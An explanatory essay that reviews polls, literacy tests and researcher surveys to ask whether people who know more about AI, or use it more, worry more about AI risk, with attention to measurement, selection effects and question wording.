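# Do people who know more about AI, or use it more, worry more about AI risk?

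## What counts as familiarity, and what counts as worry

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes serious harm. It includes harms that are already happening, such as phone fraud with cloned voices, and harms that may never happen, up to human extinction. Pollsters ask the general public about it, and academics ask AI researchers. Even specialists disagree sharply. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who puts it at effectively zero.

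People who understand AI might worry less about it because they see through the scare stories, or more because they see a danger that everyone else is missing. There are surveys that support each view, partly because "knowing about AI" and "worrying about AI" can each mean several different things.

### Five kinds of familiarity

The simplest kind of familiarity with AI is use. In *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025) asked 514 adults in Germany how often they used AI at work and in private, from "almost never" to "daily". The researchers also asked participants to rate their own knowledge of AI from "poor" to "very good". This is self-rated knowledge, which also includes answers to the common poll question about how much a person has heard about AI. They then set 107 multiple-choice questions and kept 51 for the finished test. A score on factual questions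 like these is tested AI literacy.

*Consumer Preferences for AI-Based Smart Home Medical Emergency Detection Among German Adults* measures familiarity with AI through both a test and a self-rating. One test question was "What makes AI intelligent?", and the four possible answers included that AI has an artificial brain and that it acts rationally to achieve a goal. The same respondents also rated how far they agreed that they had a solid understanding of AI. Someone can fully agree with that statement and still wrongly answer that AI has an artificial brain.

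This sort of mismatch seems to be common. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave 288 Taiwanese teachers and trainee teachers a self-rating questionnaire and a test covering the same ground. The correlations between the two ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, so self-ratings accounted for at most about 6% of the variation in test scores. One cluster of 43 teachers rated themselves highly but scored poorly, and another of 59 rated themselves low but scored near the average. Many "AI literacy" scales consist of self-ratings, as Markus and colleagues point out, so a finding that AI-literate people worry less may show only that confident people worry less.

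A career in AI is another kind of familiarity, but it does not guarantee knowledge of AI safety research, which aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including by keeping them under human control. Field surveyed 111 people with graduate-level training or at least a year of professional experience in machine learning. All of them knew at least a little about machine learning algorithms. But 63% had never heard of, or knew only the name of, "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The same was true of 58% for "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. The safety researchers in the sample were slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts than the other participants. These figures are also self-ratings,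 since participants did not have to explain any of the terms.

### Four kinds of worry

General concern means being more concerned than excited about AI, or expecting its overall effect to be negative. The level of concern a poll finds depends on the answer choices it offers. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* summarizes earlier polling in which concern consistently outweighs excitement among the American public, but a substantial share of people choose "equally concerned and excited" when that option is available.

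Other questions are about specific harms. In the survey for *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), Americans rated their concern about eight outcomes on a seven-point scale. These included AI threatening the respondent's job, AI-generated calls that trick people into giving away their credit card details, and prediction software that leads police to over-police certain communities.

Extinction concern, which here means saying in a poll that one is worried AI could end the human race, is distinct from worry about these nearer harms, and a person can have a lot of both or of only one. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Their factor analysis, which groups answers that rise and fall together, put existential and immediate risks in separate groups.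 Participants thought the immediate harms were more likely. Reading headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms.

A risk estimate, often called p(doom), is the probability a person gives that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It may not match how worried they feel. Someone who says 10% may worry less than someone who says 1%.

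A hypothetical survey respondent works as a freelance translator and uses a chatbot every working day. She rates her knowledge of AI at four out of five and answers 12 of 31 test questions correctly. She has never worked in the field or heard of instrumental convergence. Her clients have been cutting her rates. She is more concerned than excited about AI, and she rates her worry about losing her job at seven out of seven. Human extinction sounds like a film plot to her, and she says she isn't worried about it. When pressed for a probability, she says 1%.

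Someone who uses AI heavily may worry about losing her job but not about extinction. She would count as evidence that heavy users worry more in a poll about jobs, and that they worry less in a poll about extinction. If she rates her own knowledge highly but scores poorly on a test, whether she counts as knowledgeable also depends on which measure is used. With five kinds of familiarity and four kinds of worry, there are twenty possible pairings, and a finding about one tells us little about the others. Public polls mostly ask about concern while researcher surveys ask for probabilities, so even a comparison of "the public" with "the experts" may compare answers to different questions.

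### Three explanations for any link

Suppose a poll finds that daily users of AI worry less than everyone else. Using AI may have made them less worried. Or they may have been less worried to begin with, and so more willing to use it. Or a third factor such as age, sex or income may affect both. For example, young men might use AI more and also worry less about most things. The poll results would look the same in all three cases. Adjusting for age, sex and income helps, but only with the factors the pollster measured.

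The same problem arises when greater familiarity is linked to more worry. In Field's sample, the people least familiar with safety concepts were also the least concerned, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be right, but people who already fear a catastrophe also have more reason to read about preventing one, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single AI safety fellowship. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was modest, at −0.23.

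Experiments can separate these explanations because they assign information at random, regardless of people's prior attitudes. Field also tried this, randomly giving each participant one of four readings, and found no significant effect. But only 87 people got past the reading stage, or about 22 per reading, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

To test whether attitudes determine who uses AI, an experiment has to change people's worry and measure their use. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions* describes such an experiment with 993 respondents. Some were told that unrestricted AI tools erode quantitative skills. Their beliefs about the effect on those skills were 0.43 standard deviations more negative than the comparison group's, a sizeable gap, but their demand for the tools hardly differed. This is some evidence against the idea that worried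 people avoid AI, though worry prompted by a survey is not the same as a long-standing dislike of the technology.

Researchers can't randomly assign people to careers or years of chatbot use, so the next best evidence comes from interviewing the same people twice. If heavy use in the first year comes before a fall in worry, that suggests people learn from using AI. If worry in the first year predicts who still avoids AI in the second, that suggests prior attitudes shape use. Comparing people with their earlier selves also removes much of the influence of fixed traits such as sex. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), 114 people reported growing dependence on AI over more than a year, while their positive and negative attitudes both faded. They seem to have cared less either way, which a study would miss if it asked only whether they were more or less worried. The products and the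 news also changed over that time, so use may not be the reason.

Panels also lose people, and not at random, so researchers can mistake dropout for a change of opinion. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) followed participants in a study of AI in museums from 2023 to 2026, as their number fell from 23 to 19. Both collection researchers left, one of them among the strongest resisters, so their absence may explain some of the apparent softening. Yearly interviews about AI may also lead people to think about it more than they otherwise would.

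*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) covers a much shorter interval. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard arguing that advanced AI threatens human extinction, and Kestin then put counterarguments to him. In the audience, 89 people estimated the risk both before and after. Most gave the same answer both times, while 29 went up and 6 went down. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, a smaller change than the median's move from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band suggests. Newcomers moved most, with 60% of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject going up and none going down. Of the ten self-described experts, none went up and two went down.

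Hearing an argument for the danger probably changed some minds here, at least for the evening. The result is weaker evidence about the effect of learning how AI works, because the talk was not about that. There was also no comparison group, the audience had chosen to come, and people may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard.

### The nanotechnology precedent

Twenty years ago, researchers faced the same puzzle with nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. Few Americans knew much about it, and those who did mostly supported it. Many observers inferred that support would grow as knowledge spread. The *Nature Nanotechnology* article *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008) calls this conjecture the "familiarity hypothesis". Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor, and several colleagues tested it.

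Kahan, Braman and colleagues surveyed 1,862 Americans online in December 2006, and they describe the full design in the working-paper version, *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008). About 1,500 people read only a brief definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on its possible benefits, such as better treatments for disease, and one on its possible risks, such as harm from breathing in the particles. Because the study compared two separate groups instead of the same people before and after reading, no one could change an answer just to seem open-minded.

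The usual pattern appeared among people who read only the definition. Of those who had already heard "some" or "a lot" about nanotechnology, 81% thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, against 47% of the rest. (One sentence in the working paper swaps the figures for the familiar group, but its table has them right.) If familiarity caused this difference, the two extra paragraphs should have made people more favourable. Instead, the average rating was almost the same, at 2.66 without the extra information and 2.65 with it, on a four-point scale where higher means more benefit.

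Although the overall average stayed flat, responses to the information differed by people's values. Individualists, who favour markets and private choice, averaged 2.62 without the information and 2.73 with it. Communitarians, who put more weight on collective interests, averaged 2.70 without it and 2.54 with it. These differences are small, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach significance, so their claim to have "strongly confirmed" the split is slightly too strong. The lack of an overall rise in approval is the more reliable result.

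Their best evidence for a third factor is that people who knew about nanotechnology were also less worried about private gun ownership, mad cow disease, nuclear power and gay marriage. Learning about nanotechnology would not change how people feel about those issues. People familiar with nanotechnology were more likely to be male, white, educated and individualistic. The researchers estimated a 63% chance of familiarity for a strongly individualistic white man with a doctorate, and 10% for an African American who was otherwise average. Kahan said in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) that technology enthusiasts "tend to learn about new technologies before other people do".

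Later experiments showed that the split depends on who presents the arguments. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) reports that people tended to side with whichever fictional expert seemed to share their values. When both sides of the debate included such experts, the groups' views moved closer together.

It is unclear how far the nanotechnology findings apply to AI. More than 80% of those surveyed in 2006 had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, and few people could say the same of AI now. So enthusiasm may no longer determine who has heard of AI, but it may still strongly influence who uses it daily or builds a career in it. Reading two paragraphs is also very different from using a technology for months. But if an AI poll finds no overall link between knowledge and worry, knowledge could easily go with more worry in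 some groups and less in others, so that the two links cancel out in the average.

### Who answers, and mean against median

A selection effect is a difference between groups caused by who joins or answers, rather than by what membership does to people. People choose whether to take up a subject and then whether to fill in a survey about it, and the second choice alone can change a result considerably.

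Imagine a field of 1,000 researchers. One hundred of them put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and the other 900 put it at 5%. The true mean is 9.5%. Now suppose that 20% of the worried answer a survey and only 10% of the others do. The survey brings in 20 worried replies and 90 unworried ones, so the worried have grown from 10% of the field to about 18% of the sample. The mean of the replies is

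(20 × 50% + 90 × 5%) ÷ 110 ≈ 13.2%.

The average risk estimate has gone up by more than a third, although nobody has changed their mind. The median, the middle answer when all the replies are put in order, is still 5%, and it would stay there until worried people were more than nine times as likely to answer as everyone else.

That makes the median look more reliable than it is. It doesn't move here because the example has only two opinions in it; when answers are spread out, extra worried replies will usually shift the median too. The median also doesn't reflect how worried the worried respondents are, and would be 5% even if they all said 99%. It describes a typical respondent, while the mean also reflects the size of a minority's high estimates. In real data the two can differ widely. Kestin and Soares quote a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers answered a question about extinction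 or similarly severe disempowerment with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

A few very high estimates would produce a gap like that even if everyone answered, so it does not prove that worried researchers were more likely to reply. The bias could also run the other way, if the people most dismissive of the subject were especially eager to respond. Field, whose survey had a response rate of about 10%, suspects that people interested in safety were more likely to take part but cannot confirm it, because the other 90% or so never gave their views.

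## Polls and literacy tests of the general public

### Users and non-users

People who use AI a lot expect better things from it than people who don't. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, surveyed 1,320 American adults in June and July. Its "heavy users" had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and its "non-users" had not used it in that time. Among non-users, 9% thought AI's effect on the United States over the next ten years would be positive and 54% thought it would be negative. Among heavy users, 29% gave each answer.

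After allowing for weighting, the 25-point difference in pessimism has a margin of error of about 10 points. The centre had asked the same question in February and March, when the difference was 12 points (46% against 34%). So heavy users seem to be less pessimistic, but it's hard to say by how much.

The gap was much smaller for some specific harms. The table shows the percentage of each group who expected AI to have a negative effect over the next ten years, with the percentage who expected a "very negative" effect in brackets.

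| Expected effect on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The United States overall | 54 (34) | 40 (21) | 29 (13) |
| Education and skills | 49 (34) | 42 (26) | 31 (17) |
| Children's safety online | 66 (51) | 63 (41) | 55 (30) |
| Employment and jobs | 58 (41) | 59 (32) | 57 (26) |
| Personal privacy | 68 (51) | 69 (46) | 69 (39) |

Heavy users were about as likely as non-users to expect harm to jobs and privacy, although they were less likely to call the effect "very negative". The groups differed more on benefits. For education, 44% of heavy users expected a positive effect, against 14% of non-users. For medical research, which the centre asked about only in the spring, the figures were 72% and 31%. So a good part of the heavy users' optimism about the country may come from seeing more benefits rather than dismissing the harms.

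The spring survey also asked people whether they worried about losing their own job or hours to AI. Among people with a job, about 46% of non-users and 42% of heavy users were worried, a difference too small to be reliable in a sample of this size. Among all respondents, heavy users were slightly more worried, at 31% against 26% of non-users, but 43% of the non-users weren't working, compared with 26% of the heavy users.

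Age probably does not explain the overall gap between users and non-users. In the summer survey, people aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to be non-users (34% against 15%), but less likely to be pessimistic about AI's effect on the country (30% against 47%). Comparing people of the same age would therefore probably widen the gap. Other differences, such as sex or income, could still explain some of it.

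Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both surveys, so its data could help show whether using AI changes people's opinions. But the published tables report changes in opinion only for the panel as a whole, where the share expecting a negative effect barely changed. They don't show whether people who started using AI between the surveys became more positive.

YouGov, a polling company that uses an opt-in online panel, found an even larger gap in March 2025. Among Americans who used AI tools at least weekly, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 17% expected a negative one. Among everyone else, 19% expected a positive effect and 50% a negative one. Weekly users were also more likely to think that AI would become more intelligent than people (56% against 43%), so their optimism doesn't seem to come from thinking AI is weak.

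### People who say they know a lot

People who say they know a lot about AI are sometimes more worried about it, at least when asked about extinction. In YouGov's late 2024 poll, 36% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew "a great deal" about AI.

Only 12% of the 1,110 respondents claimed to know that much, or about 133 people. The margin of error for a simple random sample of that size is

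1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 133) ≈ 8.5 percentage points.

Weighting makes the subgroup's margin of error larger. YouGov reports a margin of about 4 points for its whole sample, while the simple formula gives 3, so a more realistic margin for the subgroup is 11 or 12 points. The 36% also includes the self-described experts. Without them it would be about 34%, which leaves a gap of 15 points, give or take 12. The difference is probably real, but it could be as small as three points.

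General concern shows the opposite pattern and is lower among people who have heard more about AI. The Pew Research Center asks Americans how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. In December 2022, 31% of those who had heard "a lot" about AI were more concerned than excited, compared with 39% of those who had heard "a little". Pew's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* shows that these figures had risen to 47% and 58% by August 2023. The second survey had 11,201 respondents, so its 11-point gap is unlikely to be due to sampling error.

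The two results needn't conflict, because someone can be excited about AI in daily life and still think it might kill everyone. People who follow the subject closely may be more enthusiastic about AI products and also more familiar with the arguments for catastrophe. It's also possible that many of the 12% in YouGov's poll overrate what they know. Neither poll tested knowledge, so neither can show which explanation is right.

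### Why concern hasn't fallen as use has grown

In the United States, concern about AI hasn't fallen as more people use it, though one might expect it to if using AI reassures people. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was still 52% in June 2026, with figures of 51% and 50% in between. The latest survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026), so there has been no clear movement since 2023.

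*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbot use rose from 33% of adults in 2024 to 49% in 2026. Pew changed the question between the two surveys. In 2024 it asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had "ever used" one, and in 2026 it asked whether people ever use one. The older wording should also have counted people who had tried a chatbot once and given up, so the change probably hasn't exaggerated the rise.

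Overall concern about AI can stay steady even when users and non-users differ in how concerned they are. Suppose a third of adults use chatbots, and 40% of them are mainly concerned about AI, compared with 55% of everyone else. The national figure is then 50%. Now suppose use grows to half of all adults.

- If the new users come to feel the way existing users do, the national figure falls to 47.5%. Bad news about AI that raises concern by 2.5 points in both groups would cancel the whole effect.
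- If the new users keep the views they already had, the national figure stays at 50%. Concern among users goes up to 45%, although nobody has changed their mind.

So a flat national trend is weak evidence about whether using AI changes how much people worry. Even if using AI made each new user a good deal less worried, the national average would fall by only a couple of points.

Pew's surveys show a similar pattern. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI grew by 7 points between December 2022 and August 2023. Moving that many people from a group with 39% concern to the group that had heard a lot, with 31%, would lower the national figure by about half a point. The figure instead rose by 14 points, because concern increased sharply both among people who had heard a lot and among those who had heard only a little. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and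 Its Impact on People and Society*, found that awareness had grown further by June 2025, when 47% of adults had heard a lot. General concern stayed at about half.

Users have become more pessimistic too. In YouGov's June 2025 poll, 27% of weekly users expected AI to have a negative effect on society, up from 17% in March. Some people who already used AI probably became more pessimistic, though the samples are too small to be certain. Weekly users also grew from 28% to 32% of the public, but if all the new users had been as pessimistic as the average non-user in March, they would have raised the figure to only about 21%. The share of the whole public concerned about extinction rose from 37% to 43% over the same three months.

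Young adults are among the most frequent users of chatbots, yet their general concern about AI rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, as McClain and Park report. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73%. Young people who use AI may still be more positive than those who don't, but greater use has not prevented concern from rising in the group as a whole. Fear for their job prospects seems a likely reason for the rise.

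### Comparing countries

The link between familiarity with AI and worry about it can run in opposite directions within countries and between them. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) describes Pew surveys in 25 countries. In many of them, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited about it. In South Korea, 39% of those who had heard a lot were more excited than concerned, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little.

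Across the 25 countries, however, greater awareness goes with slightly more concern. In the national percentages from Poushter and colleagues, the share of people who have heard a lot about AI correlates at about 0.36 with the share who are mainly concerned. With so few countries, that could easily be chance, and there are many exceptions. In Japan, 53% had heard a lot and only 28% were mainly concerned, while in Brazil the figures were 22% and 48%. But there is no sign here that better-informed countries worry less.

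Wealth may be one reason for the difference. People in richer countries have generally heard more about AI, with a correlation of 0.81 between awareness and GDP per capita. The Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* suggests that job losses are also a more prominent worry in rich countries, where more people do service work that generative AI can automate. If so, wealth raises both awareness and concern at the national level. Within a single country, where everyone lives in the same economy, the people who have heard most about AI can still be more excited about it.

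Missing answers could also explain some of the pattern. In a few countries, people who knew less about AI were less likely to say how they felt about it. People who don't answer are counted in the total but not among the concerned, so the polls may understate concern in countries where awareness is low.

Pew asked how much people had heard about AI, while a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG asked about their use of it. The survey covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, and more than half were unwilling to trust AI, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) report in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* that 66% used AI regularly and about half didn't feel they understood it. People in emerging economies reported more AI training and literacy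 than people in advanced ones.

*Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), an annual survey by the polling company Ipsos, suggests that people in emerging economies also tend to be more optimistic about AI. People in Asia and Latin America were more likely than average to think that AI has more benefits than drawbacks. This gives some support to the idea that people are more hopeful about AI in places where they are comfortable with it. But the survey results are averages for very broad groups of countries, and they don't show that using AI makes people hopeful. Faster economic growth or different expectations of technology might also explain their optimism.

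Gillespie and colleagues find that people in emerging economies report more AI literacy, while Pew finds that people in poorer countries have heard less about AI. Differences in recruitment may help explain this. Gillespie and colleagues used online panels, whose members in a poorer country probably have better internet access than most of their neighbours. Pew interviewed people face to face in countries such as India, Kenya and Nigeria.

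Ipsos also found that almost equal numbers of people said AI makes them excited and said it makes them nervous, and they were often the same people. This is a good reason not to treat low excitement as high worry, or the reverse.

### What happens when researchers test knowledge

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, tested people's knowledge of AI instead of relying on self-ratings. They found that lower knowledge went with greater receptivity to AI, meaning a greater inclination to use it or have it used for them. This held in country-level data and in most of the tasks they tried across six further studies. Of 301 online respondents, 64% expected the people who understand AI best to be the most receptive.

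The researchers wrote two multiple-choice tests. The first had 25 questions on where AI is used, how it works, and the practices and rules that apply to it. They chose these from 47 candidates with advice from data scientists and programmers. For the second, they had the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT write one question for each of 17 skills that earlier research had identified as the core of AI literacy.

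The country comparison used a 2021 index of each country's AI "talent", rather than either test, and an Ipsos survey from the end of that year. The index combines measures such as AI job titles, programming activity and online coursework. The survey covered whether AI products make life easier, have more benefits than drawbacks, and so on. Across 27 countries, agreement with these positive statements was about 6 points lower for each doubling of the talent score. Adjusting for income, education and life expectancy through the Human Development Index reduced this difference to a little under 4 points. However, an index of specialists and coders is a poor measure of what ordinary people know, and the survey predates ChatGPT.

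The six studies of individuals are better evidence:

- Among 234 American undergraduates, lower scorers were more willing to have a chatbot help with writing assignments.
- Among 401 online workers, lower scorers reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months. This held after adjusting for general knowledge, sex, desire for autonomy and readiness to adopt technology.
- In a sample of 1,006 people chosen to match the US population, lower scorers were more willing to let AI do jobs like inventing a recipe or planning a date.
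- A study of 1,000 online participants used the general statements from the Ipsos survey. Lower scorers were again more receptive, but the link was very weak.
- With 1,099 participants and 26 tasks, the link was strongest for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as judging whether a joke is funny.
- In the last study, 1,006 people considered either tasks that call for human qualities or tasks that don't. Lower scorers were more willing to have AI write an opinion piece, say, but higher scorers were more willing to have it check facts.

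Tully and colleagues attribute this to AI seeming magical. People who don't know how a chatbot produces a sympathetic reply may feel some awe at it, while those who know about training data and pattern matching are less impressed. In the nationally matched sample, lower scorers agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and those answers statistically accounted for part of their greater receptivity. The reversal for tasks like fact-checking also fits this explanation, since those tasks seem less magical.

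Careless answers may explain some of the results. People who click through a survey without reading it will do badly on the test, and their other answers will tend towards the middle of the scale. If most people rarely use AI or would rather have a human do a job, those middling answers will look like enthusiasm. Carelessness could even reverse the result on tasks where most people favour AI. However, it is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the researchers used attention checks, and excluding the 42% of undergraduates who failed theirs did not change the significance of the result. A bigger limitation is that the researchers measured literacy and didn't try to change it, so the studies can't show that teaching people about AI would make them less enthusiastic about it.

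People can be willing to use AI and still worry about it. In the study of 1,000 online participants, researchers also asked how much people feared that AI would turn against humans, make them obsolete, or take away their humanity or their ability to connect with each other. Participants with lower literacy scores were slightly more receptive to AI, but they were also more afraid of it and thought it was less capable. When the researchers adjusted for fear and perceived capability, the link between low literacy and receptivity became stronger. People with less knowledge seem to have been drawn to AI despite their fears.

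The difference in fear was small. People who got five more of the 17 questions right scored about half a point lower on average on the seven-point fear scale, and test scores explained only about 1% of the variation in fear. YouGov found the opposite pattern, in that people who claim to know a great deal about AI are more worried about extinction. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the fear scale covers more than extinction. But self-rated knowledge was barely related to test scores among the Taiwanese teachers. If the same is true of Americans, the people who say they know the most about AI and those who actually do may be largely different people.

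## Surveys of AI researchers

### How experts differ from the public

People who work on AI are much more optimistic about it than the general public. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) at Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in the second half of 2024. They found the experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences and emailing those who lived in the United States. Some of the conferences were about business, policy or ethics, so not all the experts build AI systems.

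| Percentage who | US public | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expect a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 17 | 56 |
| Are more concerned than excited | 51 | 15 |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs | 64 | 39 |
| Are highly concerned about job losses | 56 | 25 |
| Are highly concerned about less human connection | 57 | 37 |
| Are highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66 | 70 |
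| Are highly concerned about biased decisions | 55 | 55 |
| Worry more about too little regulation than too much | about 60 | 56 |

The experts worried much less about jobs but just as much about bias and false information. Only about one in ten people in each group expected AI to be good for elections. Similarly, Annenberg's heavy users were less gloomy about the country as a whole but no less worried about privacy.

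Knowledge is only one possible reason for the experts' optimism. The experts were also more likely than the public to expect AI to benefit them personally (76% compared with 24%). Someone whose career depends on AI may feel good about it for that reason alone, and people who dislike AI are less likely to enter the field.

The experts were also mostly men, and men are more positive about AI in both groups, but this explains only a little of the gap between experts and the public. Among the experts, 63% of men, 36% of women and 56% overall expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, which implies that about three-quarters were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the experts' figure would fall to about 50%, still nearly three times the public's.

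In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a larger survey. They analysed 4,260 replies from researchers in 92 countries, collected in June and July 2024. Only 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 government survey. But when asked to pick AI's negative effects from a list, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

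The survey also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of researchers named existential risk, which O'Donovan and colleagues see as a corrective to the attention it gets. But even the most common answer, malicious use, came to only 11%. Some other categories were closely related to existential risk, including "alignment and control" (4%) and "advanced AI" (2%). Adding these to the 3%, along with human disempowerment and general worries about safety, brings the total to 12% at most. Even someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may worry more about disinformation, which is already happening.

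### Optimists who give a real chance of extinction

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asks AI researchers to estimate probabilities. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Several questions were about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

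Most respondents (68%) thought such machines were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Depending on the question, the median estimate of this risk across all respondents was 5% or 10%, and between 38% and 51% of respondents put it at 10% or more.

Experts can have little general concern about AI without thinking that a catastrophe is very unlikely. A researcher might put the chance of a good outcome at 70%, a neutral one at 15%, a moderately bad one at 10% and extinction at 5%. In Pew's survey, she would probably say that she was more excited than concerned. O'Donovan and colleagues summarize a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, which found that 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public.

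The median estimate has been fairly stable. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes AI Impacts' first survey, from 2016, in which researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5%. AI Impacts says its medians for extinction or something similar were never below 5% in the surveys up to 2023.

Researchers' expectations about timing changed much more than their risk estimates. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported that researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2059, only slightly earlier than the 2061 estimate from six years before. The 2023 survey put that date at 2047. The typical researcher therefore seems to have expected this technology much sooner without thinking it much more dangerous. The 2023 survey covered more venues, but AI Impacts found similar risk estimates in the larger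 pool.

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, on AI Impacts' 2024 survey, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". This suggests that researchers are still worried, but it can't show whether the median answer has changed.

In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Baobao Zhang and colleagues report that 68% of machine learning researchers wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority, up from 47% in a similar survey in 2016. On average, the researchers rated their own familiarity with AI safety as moderate. The survey's definition of safety included making systems more robust and trustworthy, so many of the 68% may have been thinking about unreliable software rather than extinction.

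AI has advanced a lot since 2024, and researchers' opinions may have changed. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. People can hold this policy view for reasons other than a high risk estimate.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of "a real risk" that AI could soon advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it, and asked the US government to support work on ways to slow it down. Because they chose to sign, we can't tell from their number how common their view is. But their example shows that people can know a great deal about AI, and depend on it for their careers,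 and still take this danger seriously.

### Whether more thought goes with higher estimates

AI Impacts asks respondents how much they have thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. In 2023, those who answered "very little" or "a little" had a median risk estimate of 5%, the same as the whole sample.

It would be a mistake to conclude that thinking about the subject makes no difference. Many people answer in round numbers, and a median can stay at 5% even when one group's answers are a good deal higher. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 respondents have given the subject little thought and the other 400 have given it more:

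| Estimate | Little thought (600) | More thought (400) | Everyone (1,000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| 5% | 240 | 100 | 340 |
| 10% | 180 | 220 | 400 |
| Median | 5% | 10% | 5% |

The median for people who have thought more is twice as high, but the first group and the whole sample have the same median. Comparing people who have thought very little with people who have thought a great deal would be a better test, though it couldn't show whether more thought leads to higher estimates or the reverse. Safety specialists give higher estimates, but they chose their specialty.

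Researchers' worry about AI risk may depend more on what they expect AI to become than on how much they have thought about it. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, is inevitable. About 5% of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were more likely to worry about hype (10% against 2%).

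Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Taking AGI seriously seems to make some researchers more worried and others more eager, and a few may be both.

### The dispute over AI Impacts' method

Critics have objected to both AI Impacts' questions and its sample. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objects that some questions ask people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher takes for granted. Someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction if such machines arrive, but doubts that they will, would put the overall chance below 5%.

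Dietterich's criticism of the question about extremely bad outcomes is fair, but it doesn't explain the headline result. The median answer was also 5% for another question, about "future AI advances" causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, which didn't assume that machines would outperform people at everything. His objection is still a good reason not to treat the questions as interchangeable.

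The wording of a question can make a large difference. Another version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Its median was 10%, even though loss of control is only one way AI advances could lead to that outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered the two versions, but AI Impacts assigned them at random, so the groups should have had similar views. Mentioning loss of control probably made the danger easier to imagine.

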